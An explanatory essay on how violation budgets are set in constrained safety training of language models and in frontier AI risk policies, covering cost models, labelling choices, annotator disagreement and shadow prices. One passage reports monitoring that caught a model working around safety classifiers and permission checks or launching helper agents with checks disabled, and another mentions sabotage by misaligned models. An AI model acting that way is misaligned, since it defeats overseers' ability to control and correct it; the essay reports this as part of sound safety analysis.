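# How violation budgets for AI are chosen, and who chooses them

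## What a violation budget is in training and in company policy

A violation budget is the amount of unsafe behaviour or risk that a rule permits. Researchers who train language models can set a numerical limit on measured harm and train the model to be as useful as possible within it. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how much severe risk they will accept, usually in words rather than numbers. In both cases, someone has to decide that an amount above zero is acceptable and how large it may be.

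*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) describes a small experiment with a violation budget in training. Han used 120 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones to train a model that answers questions about images. The model had two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It was to be as useful as possible while helping with at most 10% of the harmful requests and refusing at most 10% of the legitimate ones. The second limit guards against over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because it looks risky. Without a check like this, a model could meet the harm limit by refusing everything. A second language model estimated the probability that each response gave real help with a harmful request, and the training program compared the running average of those estimates with 10% after every step.

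Anthropic made a company-policy decision about risk in the late summer of 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report of test results for the release, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had reported this change in August and attributed it to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain whether, and why, the benefits of its models justify the risks it has found. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. The card's summary gives no probability for "low", and the policy also defines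 catastrophic risk in words, as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

### The limit as a constraint

The training version has an exact form:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d$$

$\theta$ stands for the model parameters that training changes. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. $D$ is the distribution of training prompts. $R$ is the reward, a score for usefulness, and $C$ is the cost, a score for harm where higher is worse. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts drawn from $D$ and the model's responses to them, and $d$ is the violation budget. In Han's run, $C$ is the estimated probability of harmful help, the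 average covers only the harmful prompts, and $d$ is 0.10. A second constraint of the same form limits refusals of the harmless prompts.

The mathematics is older than language models. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied it to them in *Safe RLHF*. They first required the cost to stay at or below zero for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores on its own outputs, has no easy way to guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead and added a number, $d$, to control how often the model produces harmful responses. (Their $d$ has the opposite sign, so the average cost must stay at or below $-d$.) Most later work also limits the average cost.

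A limit on average cost does not set the percentage of responses that may be harmful. Dai and colleagues get their costs from a cost model, a network that learns from human labels to score harm, with zero as the border between safe and unsafe. Their limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. If nine responses score −5 and a tenth scores +5, the average is −4, which is within the −3 limit even though one response in ten is harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore had to measure the percentage of harmful responses separately after training. Crowdworkers found harm in 2.45% of the final model's responses on the evaluation prompts, compared with 53.08% for the model they started from.

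A limit on a probability, such as Han's, is easier to understand but still an average. A model could help with every request in a category that makes up 5% of the harmful prompts, refuse all the others, and still pass a 10% limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots as well as language models, notes that an expected budget "does not guarantee safety on individual trajectories", meaning single runs of behaviour from start to finish. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two attempts at a stricter limit. One replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

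### How training enforces the limit

A constraint on an average gives the model no signal about any particular response. Training therefore turns it into a penalty. Each response earns its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier (in full, the Lagrange multiplier), and after each step the program adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured rate} - \text{limit})\big)$$

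The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty reacts. With Han's value of 0.5 and a limit of 0.10, a measured rate of 0.14 is 0.04 too high, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.02. A measured rate of 0.08 lowers it by 0.01. These small changes accumulate, so a rate that stayed at 0.14 for fifty steps would raise $\lambda$ by 1. At $\lambda = 2$, a response with an even chance of being harmful loses 1 point, on a scale where the basic reward runs from 0 to 1. $\lambda$ has a floor at zero because a model that stayed well under its limit would otherwise end up with a negative penalty, and training would start to reward it for harm.

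Practical versions differ in detail. Han caps $\lambda$ at 10 and smooths the measured rate over several steps, so that one odd batch of prompts does not change the penalty sharply. Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive without a floor.

Many people pick a fixed penalty weight, but nobody knows in advance what a weight of 2 will produce. The developer trains, measures, changes the weight and trains again until the mixture of safety and usefulness looks tolerable. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate ones did worse than the moving multiplier. Han's result is less favorable to the moving multiplier and probably more informative. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1% harmful responses on prompts held back from training, not statistically different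 from the 7.6% of the run with a 10% limit. But Han had taken the 2 from the peak of the multiplier in the constrained run. A fixed weight of 1.42, the level at which the same multiplier settled, left harm at 12.0%, about the same as with no limit. So the moving multiplier need not yield a better model than the right fixed weight would, but it lets the developer set a limit on harmful responses, which people can argue about, without having to know that weight.

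At the optimum, the multiplier equals the rate at which reward would increase if the limit $d$ were loosened slightly. Economists call this the shadow price, and a developer can use it when choosing $d$.

### Tolerances, capability thresholds and indicators

A company's policy does not adjust automatically after every training step. A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. It describes which dangers the developer looks for, how it tests for them, and what it does when it finds them. People discussing these frameworks often confuse three kinds of limit.

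A risk tolerance is the most risk that a developer or a society will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, calls this a risk threshold and gives the example of aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An AI version would be "no more than a chance of *p* per year of an event that kills more than *N* people". Aviation regulators can set these numbers because they have long records of flights and understand well how aircraft fail. The brief says that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm in society, but that AI developers cannot yet estimate such probabilities reliably.

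Most frameworks therefore rely on capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached this threshold but not the next one, at which a model could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Crossing a threshold requires the developer to address the risk, but does not by itself make the risk unacceptable. In this case, the policy recommends a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It uses the word "significantly" where a numerical tolerance would otherwise go.

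Some capability thresholds contain numbers, which makes them easier to mistake for limits on risk. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if, among other conditions, AI progress runs at double the rate expected without much help from AI. This sets a precise limit on the speed of progress. The likelihood of a catastrophe once a model crosses that limit has to be estimated separately.

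The risk indicator sits below both. It is a measurable stand-in for risk, such as a benchmark score, with a level that triggers action. Of the three, only indicators can be measured directly by a test, and they can mislead. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, and they show how much judgement it takes to interpret a score.

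METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lays out one such chain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Most tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. From the survey it concluded that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and from that it concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. A sceptic can accept the survey and reject the last step, or the reverse, so it helps to know which part they dispute.

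### What a training limit leaves out

The training limit applies to an average score on training prompts, while the tolerance in company policy applies to the probability and severity of events in the world. A developer can meet either one and miss the other.

The limit applies to the rate of harmful responses measured by the scorer on the training prompts, and a different scorer setting or a different attack can move the real rate well away from it. Han trained two models under the same 10% limit, one with a scorer first corrected against labelled examples and one with the same scorer uncorrected. On the main held-out set, the models gave harmful responses to 4.8% and 7.6% of prompts, respectively. On HADES, a set of attacks that hide the harmful intent in specially altered images and that played no part in training, the rates were 12.8% and 23.6%.

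The constraint also leaves out severity and scale. Han's run scores each response by the probability that it gives real help, so assistance with a petty fraud and assistance with a lethal pathogen can get the same score. A 10% rate means one response if there are ten harmful requests and a hundred thousand if there are a million. Turning a training limit into a tolerance would require estimates, absent from the constraint, of how many people try, how many of them could act on what they got, and how much damage would follow.

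Some failures don't involve the model's training at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months, and downgraded the safety verdict that Anthropic had given itself in February. Turning the filters on would not have changed the model's average cost on its training prompts.

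The kinds of harm differ too. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explainer on the August report, points out that Anthropic focuses there on three catastrophic threats and leaves out harms such as false information and mass job losses. One of the three is misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model with access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. A limit on helpful answers to harmful requests does not cover such sabotage, which can happen without a harmful request.

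Conversely, a model can exceed a training budget and still fall within a company's tolerance for catastrophic risk. Before this training, Han's two-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 48.4% of the HADES attacks, far over any 10% limit. A model that small is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so a company that limits only catastrophic risk could release it, though its users might still have good reason to object.

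Another reason for caution in carrying lessons between training and company policy is that the published work on constrained training comes mostly from universities and uses small models. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on single-turn conversations. Han, at Lanzhou University, added a check on an eight-billion-parameter model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tulane University, proposes a broader method that includes constrained training as a special case, and tests it on a safety task for a language model. These experiments cannot establish how well an average-cost limit would hold in a frontier model that works for hours with tools.

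Leading laboratories may use such limits without publishing them. The training section of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the later stages of training only in general terms, as aimed at behaviour that fits the company's written constitution for Claude, and gives no numeric cost limit. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's own practice and no evidence about what other laboratories have disclosed. The card does report measured rates. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The summary gives no maximum acceptable rate, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.02% would have delayed the release.

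## Defining a violation and deciding who labels it

Before anyone picks the number for a violation budget, people shape it by deciding which harms count, writing the labelling guidelines, hiring the labellers and collecting the prompts. A 5% limit under one set of choices can allow more harm than a 10% limit under another. Dai and colleagues described all of these choices for Safe RLHF, and later work builds on their method.

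### How Safe RLHF defined harm

Dai and colleagues took 14 categories of harm from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset by some of the same researchers. The categories include terrorism, child abuse and self-harm, but also lying, adult content and discussion of divisive political topics. Annotators read each question together with its answer and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A vulgar insult and instructions for a terrorist attack therefore got the same label. No category mentions cyberattacks by name, and none covers over-refusal.

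The annotators then compared two answers to the same question, ranking them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Early consultations suggested that workers would struggle to keep the two criteria separate, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. Ranking the criteria separately seems to have helped, since annotators agreed with one another 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

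A local annotation firm supplied the workers. About 200 people applied, and the 70 who stayed had to be proficient in English and match at least 90% of the researchers' answer key. The firm checked each batch, and then the researchers checked at least 10% of it. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of those labels, and two of them had to approve a rejection. They did not ask for 100% agreement, partly because of the expense and partly because they thought it might add their own biases to the data.

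These percentages are hard to reconcile. Two people who each match the researchers on 90% of yes-or-no labels must match each other on at least 80%. The 66.53% probably describes the harder ranking task, or includes work that had not yet passed inspection, but Dai and colleagues do not define it exactly. A batch passed by matching the researchers' reading of the guidelines, so a handful of researchers decided what counted as correct for the seventy people who did the labelling.

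The researchers also chose the prompts. The first round relied mainly on public collections of safety-related questions. From the second round on, they added attacks they had written against the latest model, and at the start of every round they adjusted the mixture of harmless prompts, solved problems, unsolved problems and new attacks. The mixture affects the result because the limit applies to the average cost over all the prompts. Suppose a model's average cost is −8 on easy prompts and +2 on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is −3. With 70% easy prompts, it falls to −5, although the model has not changed.

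### How labels fix the zero point

The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that annotators ranked as more harmful, and $y_l$ is the less harmful one. The labels $s_w$ and $s_l$ are +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

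The first expectation uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. It trains the model to identify the worse response but doesn't set the score at which "harmful" begins. The second expectation sets that threshold at zero. If annotators called a response harmful, the loss from that label is 0.13 when the model scores the response +2, and 2.13 when the model scores it −2. Training therefore pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

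Dai and colleagues explain the zero point by imagining a response on the border between safe and unsafe. The probability that a real response is more harmful than this imaginary one is $\sigma(C)$. On this reading, a score of 0 means an even chance that annotators would call the response harmful, and −3 means a chance of about 5%. The zero point therefore reflects what those 70 annotators tended to call harmful under those guidelines.

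Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the rankings can outweigh the labels. Six responses to a prompt give six labels but fifteen pairs, and in every pair the ranking pushes one response's score up even if both responses are harmless. But the loss above includes both labels for every pair, so the labels are repeated too. With this weighting, a model free to fit a set of harmless responses would score them all below zero, because at zero the labels push the worst one's score down more strongly than the rankings push it up. Their examples of actual errors are more persuasive. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told to call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this response as unsafe, which Pandit and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to keywords.

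They replace the rankings with a classifier trained only on safe/unsafe labels. They also change the guideline so that any information that could assist malicious use makes a response unsafe, whatever the user's intent. Dropping the rankings removes the ranking problem, but the new guideline widens the definition of harm, so a violation rate from their classifier is not comparable with one from Safe RLHF.

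By contrast, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, dropped the label terms and trained their cost model on rankings alone. They still call a response harmful if it scores above zero, but without the labels, no human judgement determines where zero lies.

### Why labellers disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied disagreement in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. They fitted a short set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some people had marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better instructions would fix this mistake. Others objected when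 the chatbot changed the subject without challenging the user, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these replies safe, but the guidelines were unclear and the objections have some merit.

Clearer guidelines will not remove every disagreement, because people also differ in what they think is harmful. Oesterling and colleagues point out that the two causes are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague rule usually requires someone to choose between values. A developer can make that choice alone or consult the public, but when labellers settle a label by majority vote, they make the choice without anyone noticing.

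Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence on labellers' backgrounds in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict safety ratings even after controlling for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

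Accounting for raters' cultural zones reduced the unexplained variation between them by less than 5%, so most of the difference between individuals has other causes. But culture can decide particular cases. All five raters from one cultural group called an angry comment about the Catholic Church harmful, and none of the eight from another group did. Saakyan and colleagues counted the items that exactly one of four broad cultural groups would probably consider unsafe. These made up about 10% of items in most datasets, ranging from 3.0% to 13.9%. In the three large datasets that included raters from countries with more traditional and security-minded values, most of these items were unsafe only to that group.

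That 10% depends on generous settings. On graded scales, nearly all the datasets counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, and a group needed only three votes. With a stricter cut-off for probability, the share falls to about 3%. The 10% is a share of all items, so it does not mean that a narrow group of labellers would miss 10% of the unsafe ones.

Other studies differ on how much annotators' backgrounds affect their ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports very low agreement on DICES (0.24, where 1 is perfect) but finds that demographics predict the ratings only weakly. *ModelCitizens* (2025) finds that members of the group a comment targets differ significantly from outsiders in how toxic they rate it. Outsiders missed some harms that group members saw, and saw harm in some comments that members considered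 benign. Recruiting more members of targeted groups would therefore change which responses count as violations, rather than simply raising the measured violation rate.

Language models are a cheap substitute for human labellers, but they do not solve the problem of disagreement. On questions about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of responses. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict the judgements of four cultural groups. On the one dataset that covered all four groups, the models did not reliably beat always answering "unsafe". Both teams used small or older models, so the best current ones may do better, but testing this would still require human labels.

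### How combining labels changes the rate

Suppose that each response in a test has a 30% chance of seeming harmful to any one labeller, and that labellers judge independently. With one labeller per response, the measured violation rate is 30%. With three labellers and a majority vote, it is 21.6%. If one objection among the three is enough, it is 65.7%, and if all three must object, it is 2.7%. A majority vote among eleven labellers gives 7.8%, so the same responses would meet a 10% limit with eleven labellers voting but exceed it with three.

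A larger panel is more consistent because individual slips cancel out, but its majority vote also hides the views of a minority that consistently disagrees. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged each of a sample of responses chosen to lie near the border of the rules. Individual judgements matched the benchmark's own label 72.6% of the time, and the majority's matched 82.7%. The higher match may not mean greater accuracy, because a language model produced the benchmark's labels and the figures don't distinguish mistakes from reasonable dissent. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some responses unsafe that the overall majority had passed.

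A developer who wants to protect minorities could count a response as a violation whenever a majority of any one group objects. By Saakyan and colleagues' count, this would raise the violation rate by about ten percentage points on most of their datasets, compared with a rule that requires two groups to object. The stricter rule may suit slurs but not political argument, where it would let the most easily offended group set the limit for everyone.

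What people are asked to label matters as much as how their votes are combined. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, collected at least three labels for each whole conversation, with about 74% agreement, and took the majority. Under that scheme, a conversation can count as unsafe because the request was harmful, even if the model firmly refused it. *Aegis2.0* therefore used a panel of language models to recheck the response in every conversation that people had marked unsafe. Without that step, a model that refused every harmful request could have appeared to violate the rules every time.

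### What the limit can apply to

With scores in hand, someone still has to choose which feature of them to limit. An average within the limit can still include a seriously harmful response. With nine costs of −5 and one of +10, the average meets Dai and colleagues' later limit of −3:

$$\frac{9\times(-5)+10}{10}=-3.5$$

The harmful response could score as high as +15 before the average reached the limit. An average score of −3.5 converts to a 3% chance of harm, but converting each of the ten scores to a probability before averaging gives nearly 11%.

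In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation", because very safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average. They started with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make it safer. A result in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) suggests the same weakness. Their preferred model had an average cost of −0.58 against a limit of 0, with a spread of ±16.70. If the costs followed a bell curve, almost half of the responses would have counted as harmful.

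Peng and colleagues instead require every response to have a cost of zero or less. They replace each negative cost with zero before averaging, so a safe response cannot offset a harmful one. In the example, the average becomes +1, and the penalty stays until the harmful response is gone. Pandit and colleagues apply the same operation after averaging, so their penalty in the example would be zero.

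Testers cannot confirm by sampling that a language model meets a limit on every response. If 3,000 random responses contain no violations, they can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. Peng and colleagues therefore aim for safety on nearly all prompts.

**A high-confidence bound.** Any average measured on a sample may be lower than the true one by luck. HC-RLHF, the method of Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, deals with this by holding back some of the prompts for a final test. The test computes an upper bound on the average cost:

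$$U=\bar{c}+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of $m$ test responses, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that grows as the tester demands more confidence. The developer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability of approving a model that breaks the limit. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the developer has to decide what to do, such as going back to the earlier model.

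With $\delta=0.1$, the ten responses in the example give a bound of −1.4 and fail the limit of −3. A thousand responses in the same proportions give −3.3 and pass, although a hundred of them are seriously harmful. The bound accounts for the uncertainty of a small sample, but it doesn't stop safe responses from offsetting harmful ones. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. In 30 trials at $\delta=0.1$, the method never approved a model that broke the limit, which is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence.

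*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of the new model's costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before safety training. This is like sorting both sets of costs from best to worst and comparing them rank by rank. If the new model is no worse at any rank, its costs "stochastically dominate" the reference model's in the safe direction. The developer can give the worst ranks more weight, for instance by counting only the worst tenth.

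Their method, RAD, does not strictly enforce this. Its constraint adds up the improvements at the ranks where the new model is better, ignores the ranks where it is worse, and requires the total to reach a minimum. If the reference model always scored 0, the example would show an average improvement of 4.5 and could meet a required improvement of 3, even though the worst response had become much worse. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only if such reversals vanish, and report that the reversals typically nearly do by the end of training. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth would catch the problem in the example.

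In experiments with a three-billion-parameter model, the version that weighted the worst costs produced 97% safe responses, against 93% for Safe RLHF, but was somewhat less helpful. Another weighting produced only 88%, with large differences between runs. The cost model used in training also scored these responses, so the results are weak evidence about what people would find safe. Because the limit is set relative to a reference model, a poor reference model makes it easier to meet.

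| Form of limit | Result for nine responses at −5 and one at +10 |
|---|---|
| Every response at or below 0 | Fails |
| Average at or below −3 | Passes at −3.5 |
| Upper bound on the average at or below −3, with 90% confidence | Fails with 10 responses, passes with 1,000 in the same proportions |
| No worse at any rank than a reference that always scores 0 | Fails at the worst rank |

A limit on average cost is a poor choice for severe harms because safe responses can offset harmful ones. A limit on the share of harmful responses prevents this, but it counts mild and severe harms equally. A developer can reduce that problem by setting a separate limit, with a confidence bound, for each category of harm.

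### What a specification must record

Anyone who sets or judges a limit needs five facts besides the number. Changing any of them changes how much harm the limit allows. Safe RLHF's published account supplies four:

| Fact | Question to answer | Safe RLHF's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts as one violation, and does the label cover the response or the whole exchange? | A question and answer that together pose a risk in any of 14 categories |
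| Labeller | Who judges, under whose guidelines, and how do their labels combine? | 70 annotators from one firm, checked against the researchers' judgement, whose labels train a cost model |
| Prompt distribution | Which prompts does the limit cover, and in what proportions? | A mixture that the researchers adjusted before each round |
| Statistic | Does the limit apply to every response, a share, an average or the worst cases? | The average cost, tracked as a moving average during training |
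| Confidence | How sure must the tester be that the limit holds beyond the sample? | None stated |

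## Choosing the limit for a training run

Papers on constrained training explain at length how to keep a model within its limit, but say very little about how the limit was chosen. The limit is often listed in an appendix, in the same table as the learning rate. Researchers who give a reason usually say that the limit suited their model or task. That is a good enough reason in an experiment, but it doesn't settle how much harm anyone should accept.

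### The numbers in published work

Dai and colleagues do not explain in their main text why they moved Safe RLHF's limit from 0 to −3 after the first of their three rounds. My best guess is that keeping the limit at 0 would have left the second round little to correct. About half of the starting model's responses scored above zero, and the first round pushed the scores down.

The final model responded harmfully far less often than the starting model. Based on human evaluations, its Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. But these results are weak evidence for a limit of −3, because between the first and second rounds Dai and colleagues also added new attacks to the prompts, retrained the cost model and made the multiplier react four times as fast. The results don't show what a limit of −2 or −5 would have done.

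*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives a reason for its choice of limits. Its method, LARA, steers a finished model without retraining it. In the simplest version, the model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. The researchers set a limit of −4 for a small Llama model and 0.8 for a small Qwen model. They explain that Llama's average cost was already low, so a stricter limit was appropriate, while Qwen needed a more permissive one. They used the same two limits for the Safe RLHF models they trained for comparison.

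So the less safe model got the looser limit. The paper describes training its cost model on rankings, which leave the zero point arbitrary, so a reader may not be able to tell how much harm either limit allows. If zero does mean what it means in Safe RLHF, labellers would call a response that scores 0.8 harmful about 69% of the time.

Robot-control research has a longer history of setting limits. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for training systems that respect safety constraints, with a standard way to compare algorithms. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's main way to state the problem. A limit of 25 cost points per run recurs in later work of this kind. A shared limit makes algorithms easier to compare, but it doesn't show how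 many collisions a real robot should be allowed. Ray and colleagues write that robots working with people should never injure them.

A total per run, like an average, also doesn't show whether unsafe steps were isolated or consecutive. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) therefore proposes a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

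Some researchers vary the limit by task. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, used a successor to Safety Gym in which a run lasts 1,000 steps. They allowed 5 cost points in three tasks where a simulated body must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. In three navigation tasks, where each collision costs one point, they allowed 20 for reaching a goal, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons among moving obstacles. They argue that a single limit would be meaningless on easy tasks and impossible to meet on hard ones.

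They checked this by giving all six tasks a limit of 20. An algorithm with access to the true costs lost 62% of its reward on the box task (from 4.77 to 1.81) and 71% on the button task (from 8.96 to 2.62). The other algorithms also did poorly, which made them hard to rank. This is a fair argument for scaling limits in a benchmark, but a bad one in a warehouse, where scaling would allow a robot twice as many collisions because the room was crowded.

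### The price of a limit

A limit has a cost in usefulness, and the multiplier measures it. Let $V(d)$ be the highest average reward that any model can reach while keeping its average cost at or below $d$. Suppose $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier at the optimum. Then the best model under the limit also has the highest penalised score, reward minus $\lambda^*$ times cost, of all possible models. If $\lambda^*$ is above zero, the best model uses its whole allowance, so its cost is exactly $d$. For any other model $\pi$, with average reward $R(\pi)$ and average cost $C(\pi)$, this gives:

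$$R(\pi)-\lambda^* C(\pi)\ \le\ V(d)-\lambda^* d$$

Now let $\pi$ be the best model under some other limit $d'$. Its reward is $V(d')$ and its cost is at most $d'$, so:

$$V(d')\ \le\ V(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope $\lambda^*$. It touches the curve $V$ at $d$ and never drops below it, so if the curve is smooth at $d$, $\lambda^*$ is its slope there. This slope is called the shadow price, and it is the reward gained per unit that the developer loosens the limit. The derivation assumes that a suitable multiplier exists and that training finds the best model. Real training runs only come close to this, so a multiplier read off a training log is an estimate.

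A toy case shows how the price behaves. Suppose the best reward available at a harm rate of $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The price is then:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

At a 4% limit, reward rises at a rate of 2.5 per unit of additional harm allowed, or about 0.025 per percentage point. At a 1% limit, the rate is 5, or about 0.05 per percentage point. These rates hold only for small changes. Loosening the limit from 1% to 2% gains 0.041 rather than 0.05, because the rate falls as the limit loosens.

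Anyone who picks 4% in this example is treating an extra percentage point of harmful responses as equal to a loss of 0.025 of reward. If they thought it was worse than that, they should have picked a tighter limit, and if they thought it was less bad, a looser one. The choice implies this exchange rate even if they never calculated it, and most people who set limits probably haven't.

A developer may set a limit without weighing harm against usefulness, either because the law requires it or because the developer thinks certain help is wrong to give. The reward gained per unit of loosening that limit then measures how much reward the developer gives up by obeying it, and shouldn't be read as the developer's opinion of how bad the harm is. This figure is still useful for comparing limits when a model has several. Suppose it is 5 for fraud and 0.1 for insults, with both limits measured as rates.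 Loosening the fraud limit slightly would add as much reward as loosening the insult limit fifty times as far. These limits make sense if fraud is at least fifty times as bad as insults. If it isn't, the developer could tighten the insult limit and loosen the fraud limit, and so reduce total harm while keeping the model equally useful.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* contains a measured price curve. To find each price, the researchers took 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, gave more weight to responses with a higher penalised score, and searched for the multiplier at which the weighted average cost met the limit. They then measured the cost of the responses that the Llama model's picker chose with that multiplier:

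| Limit on average cost | Price | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | No solution | |

A limit of −3 has no effect, because choosing responses for helpfulness alone already gives −3.5. The multiplier rises tenfold between limits of −4.25 and −4.5, and a limit of −5 can't be met. The measured values are slightly below each limit, probably because the researchers used a high estimate of the multiplier to be safe.

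They present this curve as evidence that their choice of −4 was principled. The curve shows that the method can meet any limit within the model's reach and that −4 lies before the steep part, but −3.75 and −4.25 also lie before it. Choosing −4 over either of them requires a judgment about how much helpfulness a unit of cost is worth, which can't be derived from the curve.

The multiplier also depends on the models that score the responses. A multiplier of 0.61 means that one point on a particular cost model counts as much as 0.61 points on a particular reward model, and multiplying every reward by ten would make the multiplier ten times larger. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the responses instead, its ratings hardly changed between a multiplier of 0, the calibrated 0.6 and a much stricter 2. They argue that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into a single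 impression of quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. This explanation is plausible, but a developer with a different judge might still have concluded that safety didn't reduce helpfulness, or that the penalty had no effect.

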